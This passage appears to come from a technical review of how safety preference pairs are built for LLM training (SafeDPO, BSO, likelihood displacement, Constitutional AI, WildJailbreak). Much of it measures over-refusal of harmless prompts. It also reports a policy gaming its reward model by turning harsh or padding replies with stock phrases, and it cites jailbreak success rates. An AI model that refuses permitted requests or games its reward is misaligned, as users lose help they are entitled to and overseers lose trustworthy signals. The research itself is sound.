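Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test entries. They first trained Alpaca-7B to imitate responses from the dataset, then applied each method to the resulting model. Existing reward and cost models scored the answers. Helpfulness is rescaled so that the starting model gets 0 and DPO on helpfulness preferences gets 10. The last two columns show results on XSTest.

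| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness | Refuses safe XSTest prompts | Harmless on unsafe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45% | 0 | – | – |
| DPO, helpfulness preferences | 38% | 10 | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe winner | 50% | 9.1 | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness preferences | 76% | 0.5 | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 89% | 4.2 | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 97% | 4.6 | 12.4% | 100% |

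Filtering alone did little. Half of the model's answers were still harmful after every pair with an unsafe winner was removed, including all the both-harmful pairs (third row). Reversing the mixed pairs seems to matter much more, because those are the pairs that teach the model to give up a helpful but harmful answer.

Kim and colleagues also added the margin to the other kinds of DPO and concluded that it isn't enough by itself. But it brought one of them, DPO on harmlessness preferences, closer to SafeDPO than that conclusion suggests. This method keeps both-harmful pairs and treats the less harmful response as the winner. With Δ at 10, its share of harmless answers rose from 77 to 94 percent, compared with 97 percent for SafeDPO, and its helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 3.4, compared with 4.9. SafeDPO also ranks pairs of safe responses by helpfulness, which could explain part of the remaining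 gap, so dropping both-harmful pairs probably contributed only a little.

Human evaluators found SafeDPO and Safe RLHF about equally helpful and about equally safe, at 94.3 and 93.2 percent, on two answers to each of 100 prompts. SafeDPO's clearer advantage is that it trained in 23 minutes, compared with almost 10 hours for Safe RLHF and its two scoring models, and needs no harmlessness rankings.

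Its main drawback is over-refusal. SafeDPO refused, fully or partly, 31 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. On their conference poster, Kim and colleagues present this conservativeness as a consequence of requiring strict safety. But that requirement can't fully explain it, because a perfect policy would still answer the shop owner's question about how thieves get goods past the till. The model has to generalise from its training pairs, and every reversed pair trains it to favour a safe response, often a refusal, over a more helpful answer. Unless the training data also includes enough similar-looking harmless questions that get answered, the model learns to refuse harmless questions too.

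### The same rule from a finite penalty

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, reach the SafeDPO loss by subtracting a finite penalty P from the reward of each unsafe response. Let s be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The best policy then has these odds for the preferred response against the other:

π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x) = π₀(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) × exp((r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) / β) × exp(−P(s⁺ − s⁻) / β)

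Training moves the policy's odds towards the product of the starting model's odds, the difference in helpfulness and a correction for safety. Nguyen and colleagues measure the mismatch with Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that each come from a convex function. One of these gives exactly the SafeDPO loss, with the margin Δ equal to the penalty P. The margin, which Kim and colleagues had added to speed up training, therefore follows directly from penalising harm.

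In this derivation, the case for dropping pairs with two harmful responses depends on an extremely large penalty. For the tips and the plan, s⁺ − s⁻ is zero, so the safety factor is 1 and the loss is the same as for an ordinary DPO pair. The ideal policy's probabilities for both responses go to zero only as P grows without limit. Nguyen and colleagues drop such pairs because ranking two responses that the ideal policy would almost never give provides no useful training signal.

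They also reverse mixed pairs for a practical reason. Suppose annotators find the plan more helpful than the refusal, and P is 30. If the pair stays in that order, its loss at the start of training is almost zero, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Reversing the pair gives a loss of about 30 and a gradient close to its maximum. This largely removes the need for a huge penalty, which would make training unstable.

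In tests on models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, a version of BSO that pushes harder on badly ranked mixed pairs was both safer and more helpful than SafeDPO. On the smaller model, a penalty of 30 worked best, and harmlessness fell at penalties of 40 or more. All these versions drop pairs with two harmful responses, so the results don't show whether dropping them helped.

### A scorer can use pairs that hurt a policy

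Meta kept both-harmful pairs when it trained its reward models for Llama 2 in 2023. Annotators had recorded how much better the chosen response was, on a four-step scale, and Meta used this rating to set a margin m:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better" and fell to 0 for "negligibly better". If an annotator rated the vague tips significantly better than the detailed plan, the reward model was trained to score them far apart, even though both were unsafe.

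A cost model can use the same pair more safely, because the labels teach it to score both responses above zero, meaning harmful, and the comparison teaches it to score the plan higher than the tips. Suppose it gives the plan a cost of 3, the tips 1 and a refusal −2. During reinforcement learning, a policy that mostly gives the plan gains by moving to the tips, and gains more when it happens to refuse. If the cost model had never compared two harmful responses, it might score the plan as less harmful than the tips and push the policy toward the plan.

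DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. When the tips are labeled as better than the plan, training on that pair pushes the policy to favor the tips over the plan, and nothing in that step marks the tips as unacceptable.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared direct preference optimization (DPO) with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. In the Safe RLHF data, they labelled the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. Pairs with two harmful responses were therefore kept, with the less harmful response preferred, as in the HH dataset.

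| Method | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, both-harmful pairs dropped | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| PPO with a reward model | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Dropping the both-harmful pairs made the DPO model safer and considerably more helpful. PPO did better still on both measures, apparently without dropping them. The two methods differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the pairs helped PPO. But comparisons between harmful responses should help the reward model rank the responses that the policy writes during PPO training, some of which are harmful in new ways.

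When Xu and colleagues also removed the pairs of two safe responses, the DPO model's safety rate rose to 95.8 percent, but its helpfulness fell below its level before any filtering. The remaining pairs, each with one safe and one harmful response, taught the model to be safe but not which safe answers were useful.

The DPO results favour dropping both-harmful pairs when training a policy directly. For a reward or cost model, the argument for keeping them is that they carry information about severity that safe and unsafe labels alone convey poorly. A policy trained without them learns nothing directly about severity, so if an attack gets past a SafeDPO model's refusals, no comparison has taught it to prefer vague tips to a working plan. The harmless ratios that Kim and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues report don't measure this difference, because both responses count as harmful.

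### When the preferred response becomes less likely too

DPO can reduce its loss while making both responses in a pair less likely. Suppose training on the tips and the plan lowers the probability of the tips from 50 to 20 percent and the probability of the plan from 30 to 2 percent. The loss falls because the odds in favour of the tips rise from 1.7 to 10. But 58 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses, which could be refusals or differently worded plans.

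In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability. They found it even when training on a single prompt with one-word answers. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply increased the probability of "Yes".

To see why, let W be the vector that a language model uses to turn its internal state into a score for each possible next word. In this one-word case, a training step changes the log-probability of another word z by an amount that depends on

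W(z) · (W(preferred) − W(rejected))

Similar words have similar vectors, so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No", or the reverse, cancels most of what they share. What remains can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. For longer responses, displacement also depends on the model's internal representations of the text, and pairs with similar representations cause more of it.

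Razin and colleagues then used DPO to try to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a general reward model chose the preferred response when both or neither were refusals. Over 70 percent of the pairs contained two refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

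Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. This argument for dropping pairs with two harmful responses differs from the one behind SafeDPO because it assumes only that the two responses are similar enough to cause displacement, not that the ideal policy has eliminated harmful responses.

The argument also counts against using pairs of two refusals, which SafeDPO keeps. But dropping them would lose comparisons between flat and thoughtful refusals, which Anthropic's red-teaming data rarely allowed. A separate reward model can learn from such a pair without directly changing the probability of either refusal.

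Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in refusal rates by keeping only the 5 percent of pairs whose two responses were least similar, as scored from the model's internal representations. Keeping up to 15 percent gave similar results. Adding a training term for imitating the preferred response also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

### Safety, refusals and quality in eight model families

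In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) compared several preference methods on models from eight families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They started from models without earlier safety training, taught them to follow instructions and then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The table averages results over the eight models. HarmBench measures how often harmful requests succeed, and a language model graded the quality of answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5.

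| Training | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Refuses safe XSTest prompts | Refuses harmless OR-Bench prompts | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 40% | 4% | 2% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 5% | 25% | 32% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26% | 7% | 4% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5% | 18% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 12% | 7% | 4% | 4.4 |

DPO and SafeDPO were the safest, but they refused many harmless prompts and gave worse answers. IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one, preserved answer quality but left the models much easier to attack. The new method, Suan, had an over-refusal rate close to IPO's and was much safer than IPO, but more than twice as many attacks succeeded against it as against DPO.

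Suan differs from DPO in two ways. It pushes less on a pair when the model already finds the preferred response more likely, whereas DPO initially pushes equally on every pair. It also penalises changes in the probability of each response separately:

loss = −log σ(log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) + τ) + β × [d(y⁺) + d(y⁻)]

Here d(y) = log cosh(½ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))), which is zero when the response is as likely as it was at the start of training and grows as it becomes more or less likely. A model can satisfy the DPO objective by making both responses less likely, but Suan penalises that. When Cherednichenko and Klypa tracked Gemma-2 during training, the preferred responses became much less likely under DPO and SafeDPO, while Suan largely prevented this.

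Displacement may contribute to the poor answers, but the training settings probably matter too. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained small sets of added weights on compressed models, with a peak learning rate 200 times the rate Kim and colleagues used. Such added weights usually need a higher rate, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, Kim and colleagues had warned that pushing too strongly on mixed pairs can degrade a model. Some attacks on SafeDPO models may have failed only because the answers were poor.

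The two papers' results also differ on which method over-refuses more. Kim and colleagues found that SafeDPO refused three times as many safe prompts as DPO on harmlessness preferences, whereas Cherednichenko and Klypa found that it refused fewer than DPO. Cherednichenko and Klypa's DPO models apparently trained only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. If so, neither of their methods used pairs with two harmful responses, and their comparison doesn't test the effect of dropping those pairs.

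### Adding a safe response

Developers can drop a pair and still use its prompt. If both responses to the shoplifting request are harmful, developers can add a thoughtful refusal and rank it above each of them, which creates two mixed pairs. They can also keep the original comparison of the two harmful responses to train a reward or cost model. The new pairs fill the main gap in the data, which is the lack of comparisons between a good refusal and harmful answers to the same request.

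The closest evidence comes from Razin and colleagues, who also ran DPO on human-labelled responses written by a varied set of other models instead of their models' own. This caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusals. The result fits the idea that clearly different responses are safer to train on, but the whole dataset changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a safe response to an existing pair.

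The policy may be very unlikely to write a response taken from another source. Xu and colleagues found that DPO works badly when its data differs too much from the model's own output. They first trained the model to imitate the dataset's safe responses, which raised the safety rate after DPO from 55.4 to 71.8 percent. Training the policy to imitate the added refusals before DPO might help in the same way.

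When a model failed to write any correct program for a problem, Xu and colleagues used a known solution as the preferred response, which is similar to adding a safe response to a pair of harmful ones. Repeated rounds of DPO still didn't improve on plain imitation. Programming is very different from refusing, but the result is a reason to test added responses before relying on them.

Adding refusals can also increase over-refusal unless good answers to harmless questions about theft are added too. If one person or model writes all the refusals, the policy may learn to prefer that writer's style, which has little to do with harm.

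### What wrong labels do

SafeDPO uses safety labels to decide which response wins, so a wrong label can do more damage than an ordinary noisy comparison. Suppose annotators mislabel 10 percent of responses, independently of one another, and the original preferences favour the more helpful response.

The tips and the plan are both correctly labelled unsafe 81 percent of the time, and the rule then drops the pair. But 10 percent of the time the plan is wrongly labelled safe, and the rule keeps the pair with the plan as the winner. In most of those cases the tips are correctly labelled unsafe, so the margin trains the model to prefer the plan even more strongly.

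Wrong labels can also cause over-refusal. In one possible pair for the shop owner's question, a useful answer is preferred to a flat refusal. Both responses are safe, so the rule should keep the pair. But if an annotator labels the answer unsafe and the refusal safe, which happens 9 percent of the time at this error rate, the rule reverses the pair and adds the margin, and the model learns to refuse the question. Real errors are probably most common in borderline cases like this one, where accurate examples matter most.

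Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits errors and biases in the labels. If a dataset also ranks responses by harmlessness, developers could use the ranking as a check, reversing a pair only if the ranking agrees with the labels and dropping it otherwise. In BeaverTails, though, the instructions require every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one, so a ranking based on a wrong label would repeat the mistake. The check is only useful if different people label and rank the responses independently.

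## What changes when models write the attacks, the responses and the labels?

Developers can repair an existing dataset by keeping, reversing or dropping pairs, or they can make the pairs differently. For the HH dataset, people wrote the attacks and chose the labels, and models wrote the responses. Models can now do all three jobs. As they have become safer, the typical uninformative pair has also changed.

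### Labels from written principles

Anthropic replaced the human harm labels in the same year it published the HH dataset. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant with human labels for helpfulness but none for harm. They reused 42,496 red-teaming prompts written by people and generated another 140,335 with a language model. They replaced the workers' judgments with short written principles, 16 for each of the method's two stages. Under one principle, the better response is the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

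In the first stage, a model trained only for helpfulness answers a red-teaming prompt, usually in a harmful way. The researchers then instruct it to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the answer. They do this four times for each prompt and train a fresh model to imitate the rewrites, along with ordinary helpful answers.

One published example is almost the same as the shoplifting case. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model first recommends going when the store is busy and taking small items. Its first rewrite advises against stealing and mentions assistance programmes and food banks. That single step turns something like the vague tips (B) into something like the thoughtful refusal (A). The later steps add little. In its second critique, the model finds nothing wrong, and in its fourth, it suggests that talk of illegality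 may be too intense for young children. The researchers found that many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and that large models did about as well when asked to rewrite without a critique.

In the second stage, the new model writes two responses to each prompt. Another language model reads them with a random principle and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. The label is the probability p that it gives to the first response. If Δ is that response's lead in score, the reward model's loss is

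loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

The loss is smallest when σ(Δ) = p. A label of 0.9 therefore trains the reward model toward a lead of 2.2 points, and a label of 0.5 trains it toward a tie, which the HH dataset did not allow. The label is still relative, so a pair of thoughtful refusals and a pair of equally detailed burglary plans would both get 0.5.

When the labelling model reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the assistants trained on them gave more extreme responses. Forcing these labels to stay between 0.4 and 0.6 gave better results. By the formula above, this limited the target lead for any pair to at most 0.41 points.

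Bai, Kadavath and colleagues particularly wanted to get rid of evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". They blamed their earlier instructions to workers, which asked only about harm. The new assistant was almost never evasive. Crowdworkers judged it more harmless than an assistant trained on the human harm labels, and it lost little helpfulness.

But the researchers had also changed the test by telling crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless responses, which favoured the new assistant over the older kind. The older kind lost harmlessness points late in its training, probably because it was becoming more evasive, although it kept getting less harmful on a separate scale of harm from 0 to 4. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the better instructions. People might also have given better labels if Anthropic had used these instructions with them,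 but the experiment didn't include such a group.

A policy can also exploit a reward model trained on labels from a model. After too much training, the assistant became harsh or added phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-teaming. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and it is much cheaper than collecting tens of thousands of new human labels.

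### Attacks with harmless lookalikes

A language model can write far more attacks than a few hundred crowdworkers can. But if every prompt about theft is an attack, adding more will only strengthen the link the reward model learns between theft and refusal. Developers therefore also generate harmless prompts that resemble the attacks.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a public dataset of about 262,000 prompts, each with one response. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. Half of the direct requests are harmful, and the other half only sound harmful, such as a question about eliminating the risk of bacteria in raw sushi. The dataset also has about 83,000 disguised harmful requests and 79,000 harmless prompts written in the same roundabout style. If all the disguised prompts were harmful, a policy could fit them by refusing anything that looked disguised.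 Because the dataset has nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in this style, that rule is wrong for about half of them.

The researchers trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 300,000 ordinary instructions and different parts of this data.

| Safety data added | Refuses safe XSTest prompts | Refuses disguised harmless prompts | Disguised attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
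| None | 8.4% | 0.8% | 71.0% |
| Harmful prompts only | 10.0% | 54.4% | 0.2% |
| All four kinds | 8.8% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

With the lookalikes, refusals of disguised harmless prompts almost disappeared, and the attack success rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points. Refusals on XSTest fell much less, perhaps because the ordinary instructions had already kept them low. The disguised test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts, which made them easier for the model than unfamiliar ones would be.

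One model in the experiment learned to imitate responses from older public safety datasets, including the preferred responses in HH and Safe RLHF. Direct harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark succeeded against it 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the model trained with no safety data and 3 percent for the one trained on all of WildJailbreak. *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests that the preferred responses were often better than the alternative but not good enough to imitate. The audit's count of harmful preferred responses in HH supports this.

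Lookalikes can resemble the attacks even more closely. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) kept the frame of a harmful prompt and replaced only the words that made it harmful. Starting from 2,500 English prompts, they produced harmful and harmless versions in 44 languages. A model that learns from these pairs can't rely on a question's topic or phrasing instead of its meaning.

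The difficulty is making sure the harmless twin is harmless. When safety experts checked a sample, they agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones. Labeling a harmful prompt harmless can train a model to answer a request it should decline, and can make a justified refusal count as over-refusal in a test. Neuwinger and colleagues also had a language model check OR-Bench, which several of the over-refusal experiments used. The model classified about 20 percent of the supposedly harmless prompts as harmful, so a perfect model might not have an over-refusal rate of zero on that benchmark.

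### Responses from one model or several

Both responses in an HH pair came from Anthropic's own models. Anyone can now collect responses from many models, but *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that taking the chosen response from the best available model works badly for safety.

The experiment used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each first trained to imitate 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. The models were then trained with DPO on preference pairs for the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and only the source of the responses varied. GPT-4o graded the trained models' answers to 100 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful if the answer got the worst of five grades. The table averages the published results over the six models.

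| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attacks that succeed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred, from the dataset | The model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
| Human-preferred, from the dataset | Human-rejected, from the dataset | 26% | 4–41% |
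| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14% | 1–29% |

For all six models, pairs made entirely from the model's own responses gave the lowest attack rate, though for two models the rate was only two points below the next best. The overall pattern was the same with prompts from the red-teaming part of the HH dataset. The source of the responses made almost no difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

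Wang and colleagues think the responses in the mixed pairs were too easy to tell apart. A simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own with almost no overlap, and the DPO loss on these pairs fell nearly to zero within the first few steps. A model can reach that loss by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning what makes an answer dangerous, and after that the pairs hardly change it. The lowest attack rates came with pairs of moderate difficulty, not with those the classifier could barely separate.

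It is unclear which features of the responses the models learned from. The researchers tried to remove the obvious differences between the paired responses in the first row, in a setting where 51 percent of attacks succeeded. Attack success was 49 percent with matched response lengths, 60 percent with cleaned-up formatting, and 53 percent with matched relevance to the prompt. With only 100 test requests, changes this small could be due to chance.

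Another, simpler reason may be that in the first three rows, nobody checked whether the chosen response was safer than the rejected one. The models had already learned from 50,000 safety examples, so some of their own responses must have been good refusals. The procedure marked those as rejected too, and DPO would have made the model's own way of refusing less likely. The first and fifth rows use the same chosen responses but different rejected ones, and the attack rate in the first is more than twice as high. In the last row, by contrast, a reward model picked both responses based on how safe they were.

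The experiment's worst results came from pairing an outside response with the model's own and assuming that the outside response was better. The dataset's original pairs, in which both responses came from elsewhere, did fairly well. Razin and colleagues likewise found that human-labelled responses from other models did not reduce refusals. The experiment therefore doesn't show that text from other models is bad in itself.

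Wang and colleagues didn't test over-refusal, but another source points to that risk. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe small chat models from the Chinese video company Bilibili. They first used refusals written by people as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. The model assigned the human wording a very low probability, and training it towards that wording raised its refusal rate and made it forget other abilities. They then used a system prompt to make the model write its own refusals, and report that these didn't have the same side effects. They give no figures, so the size of the difference is unknown.

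Training a model on refusals it wrote itself doesn't guarantee that it will refuse harmful requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes DPO on pairs that the model had generated itself. After training, the model ranked nearly all the training pairs correctly, but when it wrote freely it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. DPO compares the probabilities of two complete responses, so a refusal can become much more likely relative to a harmful answer and still be much too unlikely for the model to begin one.

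### From two harmful responses to two safe ones

Sampling both responses from the current model has another problem, which depends on how safe the model is. Suppose it answers a certain prompt harmfully with probability q, independently each time. A set of n drafts contains at least one safe and one harmful response with probability

1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Harmful answers to this prompt (q) | 2 drafts | 8 drafts | 50 drafts | Most other sets contain |
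|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4% | 15% | 64% | Only harmful responses |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% | Either kind alone |
| 2% | 4% | 15% | 64% | Only safe responses |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 5% | Only safe responses |

Mixed pairs, with one harmful and one harmless response, can be equally rare with a weak model and a strong one. Anthropic's red-teaming workers often had to choose between two harmful responses, but with a model that nearly always refuses, they would usually have to choose between two refusals.

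Many developers discard prompts whose responses are all rated about the same. For one experiment, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) drew eight responses from a Qwen3 model to each harmful prompt in WildJailbreak and dropped the prompt if all eight were safe or all eight unsafe. For DPO, *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) describes a similar rule that keeps a prompt only if the rewards of its four responses are far enough apart.

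Neuwinger and colleagues made a pair from a harmful prompt only if the model produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer in three tries. Most harmful prompts gave no pair because the model never complied. After imitation training and then DPO, the success rate of attacks on an Olmo model still fell from 21.5 to 2.9 percent. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts matched to harmful ones rose from 2.7 to 28.4 percent after imitation training, and DPO lowered it only to 19.8 percent. For Apertus, a Swiss model, DPO lowered this rate to below its starting level.

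Dropping these prompts removes the ones that always get a harmful answer, where the model most needs to improve. It also removes the ones that always get a safe answer, from which the model could still learn to prefer a thoughtful refusal to a curt one.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, keep the second kind. They argue that a stock refusal is a poor thing for a model to learn because it has little to do with the request and is easily overwritten by later training. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to 1,000 harmful prompts began with the same four words, whereas the most common opening for ordinary prompts appeared in about 1 percent of replies. In another test, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject.

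For DPO, they draw 50 candidates per prompt from the current model and score each one with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The chosen response is the safe candidate with the lowest product r × c, where r is helpfulness and c is cost. Since safe responses have negative costs, the product is very low only for a response that is both clearly safe and helpful. With invented scores, three safe shoplifting responses might compare like this:

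| Candidate | Helpfulness (r) | Cost (c) | r × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusal with explanation and alternatives | 2 | −3 | −6 |
| Flat refusal | 0.5 | −4 | −2 |
| D: nonsense | −3 | −1 | 3 |

A is chosen even though the flat refusal is slightly safer. If the model has also written a detailed plan, the plan is rejected because it has the highest cost. If no candidate is unsafe, the rule rejects an unhelpful one, in this case D. If every candidate is safe and helpful, it rejects the one with the highest product. When A and the flat refusal are the only candidates, the result is the comparison that Anthropic's red-teaming data rarely contained.

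The rule can't help when every candidate is unsafe, so Zhang and colleagues skip those prompts. They skipped 34 percent of prompts with Alpaca-7B, compared with about 12 percent with two other models. If Alpaca-7B's answers were harmful 53 percent of the time whatever the prompt, it would almost never give 50 harmful answers in a row. So even generating many drafts doesn't help with prompts on which a weak model consistently complies.

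The next table compares this method with DPO on the dataset's own labelled pairs. It shows the share of answers to harmful requests that a language model judged harmful, both immediately after DPO and after further training on ordinary instructions.

| Model | Dataset pairs | Selected candidates | Dataset pairs, after further training | Selected candidates, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
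| Alpaca | 66.3% | 58.1% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Mistral | 0.1% | 0.2% | 75.4% | 71.3% |
| Vicuna | 7.6% | 3.5% | 48.5% | 45.8% |

The new pairs helped two of the three models at first and all three after further training, but the later gains were only 2 to 4 points. Ordinary training removed most of the models' safety, whichever pairs the researchers had used.

A separate test on Alpaca suggests that drawing candidates from the model itself matters more for safety than picking the most informative one. Choosing a safe candidate at random gave 11.9 percent harmful answers after DPO, compared with 13.3 percent for the full rule, which prefers informative responses. After further training, the two were practically equal at about 61 percent. The rates straight after DPO are far below the 58 percent in the main results for the same model at that stage, so only comparisons within the test mean much.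 The better reason to prefer informative responses is that they may make refusals more useful, but the test didn't measure that.

Training on more informative refusals also didn't make the model less likely to refuse safe requests. In an experiment with imitation training, Llama-3-8B refused 9.6 percent of safe XSTest prompts after learning natural explanations and 9.2 percent after learning fixed refusals.

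### An artificial contrast

Developers can also create contrasting responses on purpose by using a model that behaves badly. *QA-LIGN* (2025) includes a DPO baseline in which the chosen response always comes from a safety-trained Llama model and the rejected one from an uncensored version of it. The label therefore records which model wrote the response, and nobody has to judge the response itself. If the policy would hardly ever write the uncensored response, making that response even less likely teaches the policy little about its own mistakes.

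The Allen Institute for AI deliberately used bad responses in the preference training of its open model *Olmo 3* (2025). It had responses that were no longer good enough to improve the model by imitation, so it paired them with even worse ones. It calls this "delta learning" and argues that the difference between two responses matters more than the quality of either. The preference data is mainly meant to improve reasoning, but it also contains safety prompts, including 927 from CoCoNot, a dataset about requests that a model should decline.

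Taken literally, delta learning would make the vague tips and the detailed plan a good pair, since one is clearly better than the other. That may be reasonable for mathematics, where learning to prefer slightly better attempts can help a model reach a correct one. For shoplifting, learning to prefer vague tips to a detailed plan doesn't necessarily teach a model to refuse. *More is Less* found that the source of the responses mattered for safety but hardly at all for general ability, which is a reason to test the two separately.

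### What developers disclose

These open reports show how developers build safety pairs, but seldom what the pairs contain. Li and colleagues at Bilibili explain where their refusals came from and report a total of over 100,000 preference pairs, which includes pairs for writing and following instructions. Neuwinger and colleagues go further and have released their prompts, refusals and code. Developers usually filter out prompts whose responses are all safe or all harmful, so it is especially useful to know how many prompts of each kind they discarded.

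The leading laboratories disclose much less. In 2024, *WildTeaming at Scale* noted that the safety training data of frontier models was closed even when their developers had released the weights. OpenAI has since explained how it rewards safe-completions, and Anthropic publishes over-refusal rates, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not released the safety preference data behind their current models. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the count that Chehbouni and colleagues made for the HH dataset on the data behind any of these models.
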